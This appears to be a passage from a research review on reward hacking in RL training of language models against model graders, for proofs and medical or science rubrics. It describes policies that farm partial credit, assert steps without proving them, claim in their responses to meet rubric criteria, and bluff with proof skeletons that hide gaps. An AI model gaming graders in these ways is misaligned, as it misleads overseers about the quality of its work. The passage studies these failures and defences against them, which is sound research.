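One member of the team, with long experience of judging model-written proofs, marked solutions to 14 benchmark problems and compared the marks with Gemini 3 Pro's. Some solutions were single attempts by QED-Nano. Others came from QED-Nano with a search, which writes many proofs, rates them itself and improves the best ones. The comments on individual proofs add detail to the finding that Gemini was occasionally a little generous. On four of the six IMO 2025 problems, the evaluator gave QED-Nano's single attempt 0 and considered the automatic marking too lenient:

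| IMO 2025 problem | What the disputed credit was for | What the evaluator blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partial work towards a wrong answer | The marking scheme |
| 4 | Faulty arguments about divisors | Gemini |
| 5 | The best strategy for only some values of the parameter | Gemini |
| 6 | Restating the problem in terms of permutations | The marking scheme |

These disagreements were probably small, since Qu and colleagues count only one disagreement in the whole sample as substantial. But all four concern failed proofs, where farming partial credit would show up. MathArena's schemes give nothing for the same work on Problems 1 and 6. QED-Nano's training schemes were written with the same method as ProofBench's, so the policy could probably earn easy marks like these during training too. The comments don't show that it learned to collect them, because Qu and colleagues didn't compare how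 often its proofs earned such marks before and after reinforcement learning.

Gemini and the evaluator disagreed widely only on the proof of Problem 2, a geometry problem, by the version of QED-Nano with a search. Gemini gave it 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof uses D for a point and later for the constant γ² + Δ², then treats D² as equal to γ² + Δ². Another long expression is wrong, and the proof skips major calculations with phrases like "a straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification". Qu and colleagues didn't consider this deliberate because other models often tried similar approaches, but those models may also have learned the habit from graders that accept such proofs. The search is another possible cause, because it keeps the proofs that the model rates highest, including false ones whose errors it can't detect.

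The check is a weak test for reward hacking. The only evaluator was a member of the team and could see Gemini's comments. For one long coordinate proof, the evaluator decided to "simply trust the LLM judge" and gave it a 7. The evaluator also checked Gemini's marks rather than those of GPT-OSS-20B, the training grader. If the policy had learned to exploit errors that GPT-OSS-20B misses but Gemini catches, Gemini and the evaluator would still have agreed. However, widespread hacking of that kind should have held back the benchmark scores, and in an early run QED-Nano's scores under Gemini rose along with its training reward.

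QED-Nano tends to use heavy computation in geometry, which Qu and colleagues link to current reinforcement learning. Marking errors may be partly responsible. In another geometry problem, one attempt used coordinates and reached a conclusion that holds only when one angle is 60°. Gemini found a mistake in the calculation but still gave 1 mark, while the evaluator gave 0. Long calculations are hard for both graders and humans to check. If graders give marks to flawed calculations more often than to other flawed proofs, training will favour computation for that reason as well as for its mathematical power.

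At the 2026 IMO, the graders that Moshkov and colleagues used were also too generous only on problems their system failed to solve. This happened even though their standard prompt gives the model the marking rules and asks it to "faithfully present your progress".

*H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematics with hints, measures reward hacking on proof-style questions. A model judges whether each proof is complete and valid. The reward-hacking rate is the share of incorrect responses that still get a process score of 3 or more. Human reviewers audit a subset without seeing the automatic judgments. The subset includes extra cases where the automatic judges disagreed. Qu and colleagues report no comparable rate for QED-Nano.

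### Grader errors that grow during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of unearned reward on medical and scientific questions. The grader can credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

To measure grader errors, they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a weighted sum of yes/no criteria as the reward. GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, gave the reward in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B gave it in others. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated

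$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion counts as an error only if all three panel models reject it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
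| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Agreement covers all criteria, including those that everyone rejects, so the two percentage columns aren't directly comparable. Still, a grader that looked tolerable on the untrained model's answers later gave most of its new credit in error. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak grader.

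GPT-OSS-20B, the grader that QED-Nano was trained against, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of the medical criteria and 90.8% of the scientific ones, almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B did. This is only mildly reassuring for proofs, because most of these criteria are about whether an answer contains something, which is much easier to check than whether an argument is valid.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, using GPT-5.4 to describe each error. The last column of the table gives a similar error in proof marking, either taken from earlier sections or made up for illustration.

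| Type of error | Share | Similar error in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The proof covers one of two cases |
| The grader treats missing content as present | 34.6% | The grader fills in the reason why the divisor sequence is bounded |
| The grader matches the topic, not the exact claim | 29.4% | The proof applies Hall's theorem to the wrong graph |

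As a grader, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same types. If that holds for proofs, rules against these errors will stay useful as graders improve.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy was trained on RubricHub, a collection of questions with rubrics. Its responses increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers flagged such claims by searching for key phrases and had another model regrade the flagged responses, quoting supporting text for every content criterion it credited. Most of the drop in score came from this regrading. A proof grader could be required to do the same,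 but it would need to quote the argument for a step as well as its conclusion, since a quoted sentence can also be a mere assertion.

Panels of strong models are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled responses. Then they compared how likely the policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric:

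$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A Δ near zero means the policy already writes such responses without seeing the rubric. Within each run, Δ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with the weak grader, Δ stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

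For proofs, Δ would be harder to interpret. A marking scheme describes the main steps of a solution, so showing it to the policy gives away much of the answer. Δ would therefore partly measure whether the policy had learned to find the official approach. A policy that learned to use coordinates to solve the problem about the point inside a triangle might show no improvement in Δ, even though its proofs were valid.

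### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader doesn't fix a faulty rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical model before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

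The suggested cause is how the rubrics assign weight. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, but its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the damage that compensation did in medical training, but the evidence is only correlational. Each setting had one training run, and the panel consists of models, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

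Unlike most of these criteria, a proof checkpoint should require a valid argument, so a strict grader applying a good scheme wouldn't reward a proof for being longer and covering more. The problem returns when a checkpoint is worded so that a proof can meet it without an argument. Even a perfect grader would give a mark for stating a bound under the divisor scheme, and for a trivial restatement under the scheme for IMO Problem 6.

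### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because any trick that satisfies a criterion earns the same reward at every step. Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria each time. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

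where w_k is the criterion's weight and s_k is 1 if the response meets it. All 16 responses to a question get the same selection, so their rewards stay comparable. At least three criteria always count.

Qwen3 models were trained on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

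| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout of rubric criteria hardly changes the policy's peak performance and mainly slows the later decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all the settings had only one training run.

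I don't think this would work well on a marking scheme. These rubrics average almost 30 criteria, many of them generic, such as asking for clear language. The scheme for the USAMO polynomial problem has four checkpoints, so the minimum of three lets the method drop only one. Dropping it can also remove the reason for the rest of the proof. The table ignores caps and compares a complete proof with two partial ones:

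| Checkpoint dropped | Complete proof | Asserts the pigeonhole step, proves the rest | Stops after the pigeonhole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |
| Reduction | 6/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| Pigeonhole | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Consecutive zeros | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Lemma | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

When the pigeonhole checkpoint doesn't count, a text that only asserts the pigeonhole step gets the same score as a complete proof. Dropping the checkpoints for related steps together doesn't solve this, because without the last two checkpoints, a proof that stops after the pigeonhole step gets full marks.

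Random dropping also leaves the incentive to farm partial credit in place. If each checkpoint is dropped with the same probability d, the average marks for a fragment, a failed attempt and a complete proof all shrink by the factor 1 − d before the division. The chance of success below which a fragment scores higher on average than a full attempt therefore stays the same. Dropping has its effect through the noise it adds, which Yang and colleagues show is largest when a response's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Such a response may well be a trick in medicine, but in a hard proof it may be the first attempt in the group to prove the key lemma.

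They mention, as an untested extension, criteria that are never dropped. A marking scheme would need at least one such criterion, for the validity of the whole proof.

### Crediting only what the response contains

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) defines vacuous credit as credit a grader gives for a criterion when the response entirely omits the required information or action. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the grader awards the credit.

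To measure vacuous credit, they add up the reward from such criteria:

$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\, m_k\, e_k$$

Here m_k is 1 if the grader credits the criterion, e_k is 1 if the response omits the required content completely, and P is the total credit available. They also tested graders directly. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete either the content that a criterion required or, as a control, generic statements. The table shows how often the graders still gave the credit.

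| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both graders kept giving credit for most of the missing content. Fan and Yoon also found that correcting a single vacuous award can change the sign of a response's advantage, so that the update discourages the response instead of reinforcing it.

Their remedy gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1 and counts only the lowest:

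$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

The scores measure whether the response satisfies the criterion and contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. Other terms penalize padding and unsupported claims elsewhere in the response. Between training stages, the system rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails, without letting minor criteria outweigh essential ones. It also pairs each question with a version that changes one relevant fact.

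On medical benchmarks, some with images, MetaRubric did better than ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons, and better than every other training method in 19. On PubMedQA, which has fixed answers and doesn't depend on a rubric, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on a dental imaging benchmark. Freezing the rubric and its weights lowered them more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Each setting had one training run.

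The deletion test would suit proofs well. A researcher could take a proof that earned the marks for a checkpoint, delete the argument but keep the conclusion, and see whether the marks survive. The three scores are harder to apply to proofs. "Hence the sequence is bounded" could pass the content check with no argument behind it, because the claim is true. It could also pass the evidence check, because Fan and Yoon let the grader rely on reliable knowledge of the subject for some tasks. For a proof, the required content has to be the argument, and the evidence has to come from the policy's own text or from results it is allowed to cite.

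Taking the minimum also works only within one criterion, so it wouldn't stop a grader from crediting Hall's theorem on the wrong graph in the cupcake problem. To do that, the credit for each checkpoint has to depend on the steps it uses:

$$\text{marks}_k = w_k \min_{j \in D(k)} \rho_j$$

where D(k) contains checkpoint k and every checkpoint it relies on. In the polynomial problem, the text that only asserts the pigeonhole step would lose the 2 marks for consecutive zeros as well. It would keep 1 for the reduction and 2 for the lemma, which stands on its own, so its total would fall from 5 to 3.

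*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a stricter rule when it trains a model to write proofs in Lean. Once an instruction fails, the reward treats every later instruction as an error. Applied to prose, this rule would give the same text 1 mark, because the lemma comes after the failed step. The dependency rule is fairer, but someone has to write down the dependencies, and a proof by another method may not have the same ones.

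The paired questions could help too. Without the condition P(0) ≠ 0, the polynomial statement is false. For example, x³ − x has only real roots, yet every quadratic that divides it has a zero coefficient. If a policy "proves" this false statement by its usual outline, that outline doesn't depend on the condition. The problem would have to say "prove or disprove" so that the policy could earn full marks for finding a counterexample.

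### Attacking the scheme before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues developed RubricArmor separately from the dropout method (*Rubric Armor*, 2026). It repairs a rubric before any policy trains on it. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but is bad. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria survive. This repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

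On nine sets of paired responses, the rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. On two sets of mathematics questions, their accuracy was 83.3% and 86.2%, compared with 70.6% and 77.6% for the directly written rubrics. Average accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of producing a real response. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

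The researchers then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 chat queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, and its lead held when the scoring controlled for length and formatting. That is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but the training didn't involve proofs, and GPT-4.1 alone judged the results.

Attacking a marking scheme is a good idea, but RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the response gets full marks, which would miss most of the problem. The three-sentence answer to the divisor problem gets at most 3 out of 7, so it wouldn't count, although 3 marks is enough reward for a model to exploit. For partial credit, an attack should count as successful whenever a text gets more marks than an expert would give it.

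RubricArmor also requires each criterion to check one thing that can fail while all the others hold. This can work for chat responses, since an answer can name the right capital but put it on the wrong continent. But a proof's later steps often have no value without the earlier ones, so splitting a scheme into independent checks would encourage errors like the one on the cupcake problem. To avoid this, the repair step would have to add dependencies and caps as well as criteria.

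Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also hard, because the confirming model has to recognise a false proof. The researchers acknowledge that its mistakes can end up in the rubric. For proofs, a model could avoid part of this problem by starting from the reference solution and removing the argument for one step, as in the deletion test, so that the defect is known in advance. In the divisor problem, a solution without the proof that the sequence is bounded should lose most of the marks. If it doesn't, the scheme needs repair. This method only tests the scheme on gaps in the official approach, but it doesn't need a judge to find the flaw, and the work is done once per problem.

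### Tightening penalties during training

Qu and colleagues suggest gradually tightening the penalties in the marking scheme, or using stricter rewards, to encourage more rigorous proofs. They didn't test either idea or give a schedule.

One simple version multiplies every mark below 7 by a factor λ that starts at 1 and falls during training. With f marks for a fragment and b for a failed full attempt, the fragment pays better when the policy's chance of success p satisfies

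$$p < \frac{\lambda(f-b)}{7-\lambda b}$$

For f = 3 and b = 1, the threshold falls from 33% at λ = 1 to 21% at λ = 2/3 and 10% at λ = 1/3. Dependent checkpoints cause no difficulty, because the change applies only to the total. The change also fits the timing in some of the medical and scientific runs, where scores began to fall only after about 200 steps. Early in training, partial marks could still help the policy with problems it can't solve.

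Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, however, which would cancel the change in groups without a complete proof until λ reached 0. The schedule would need a version of the update without that division, like the one Li and colleagues used.

Lower partial marks also make bluffing more attractive. Suppose an honest fragment gets 3 marks, and a skeleton gets 3 when the grader notices its gaps and 7 the one time in ten when it doesn't. The skeleton averages 3.4 marks, 13% more than the fragment. At λ = 1/3, the fragment gets 1 mark and the skeleton averages 1.6, 60% more. Such a schedule would discourage farming but encourage the policy to hide its gaps.

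The penalty should therefore fall mainly on claims that the proof presents as established without proving them. If a skeleton gets 0 whenever the grader catches it, it averages 0.7 marks, less than the honest fragment's 1. With these numbers, the honest fragment scores higher on average as long as the grader misses fewer than one skeleton in seven. This rule would also punish valid proofs that the grader wrongly thinks have gaps, so it would make reference anchoring more harmful.

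A small model trained under steadily stricter marking might also learn to look rigorous before it learns to be right. One of the search methods Qu and colleagues tested, taken from DeepSeekMath-V2, tells the model to reject any answer without a rigorous proof. On IMO-AnswerBench, which marks only the final answer, this method lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%. The model replaced correct answers that skipped some details with ones that looked more rigorous but could be less accurate. The method raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model. Neither model was being trained during these tests, so they are only indirect evidence of this risk.
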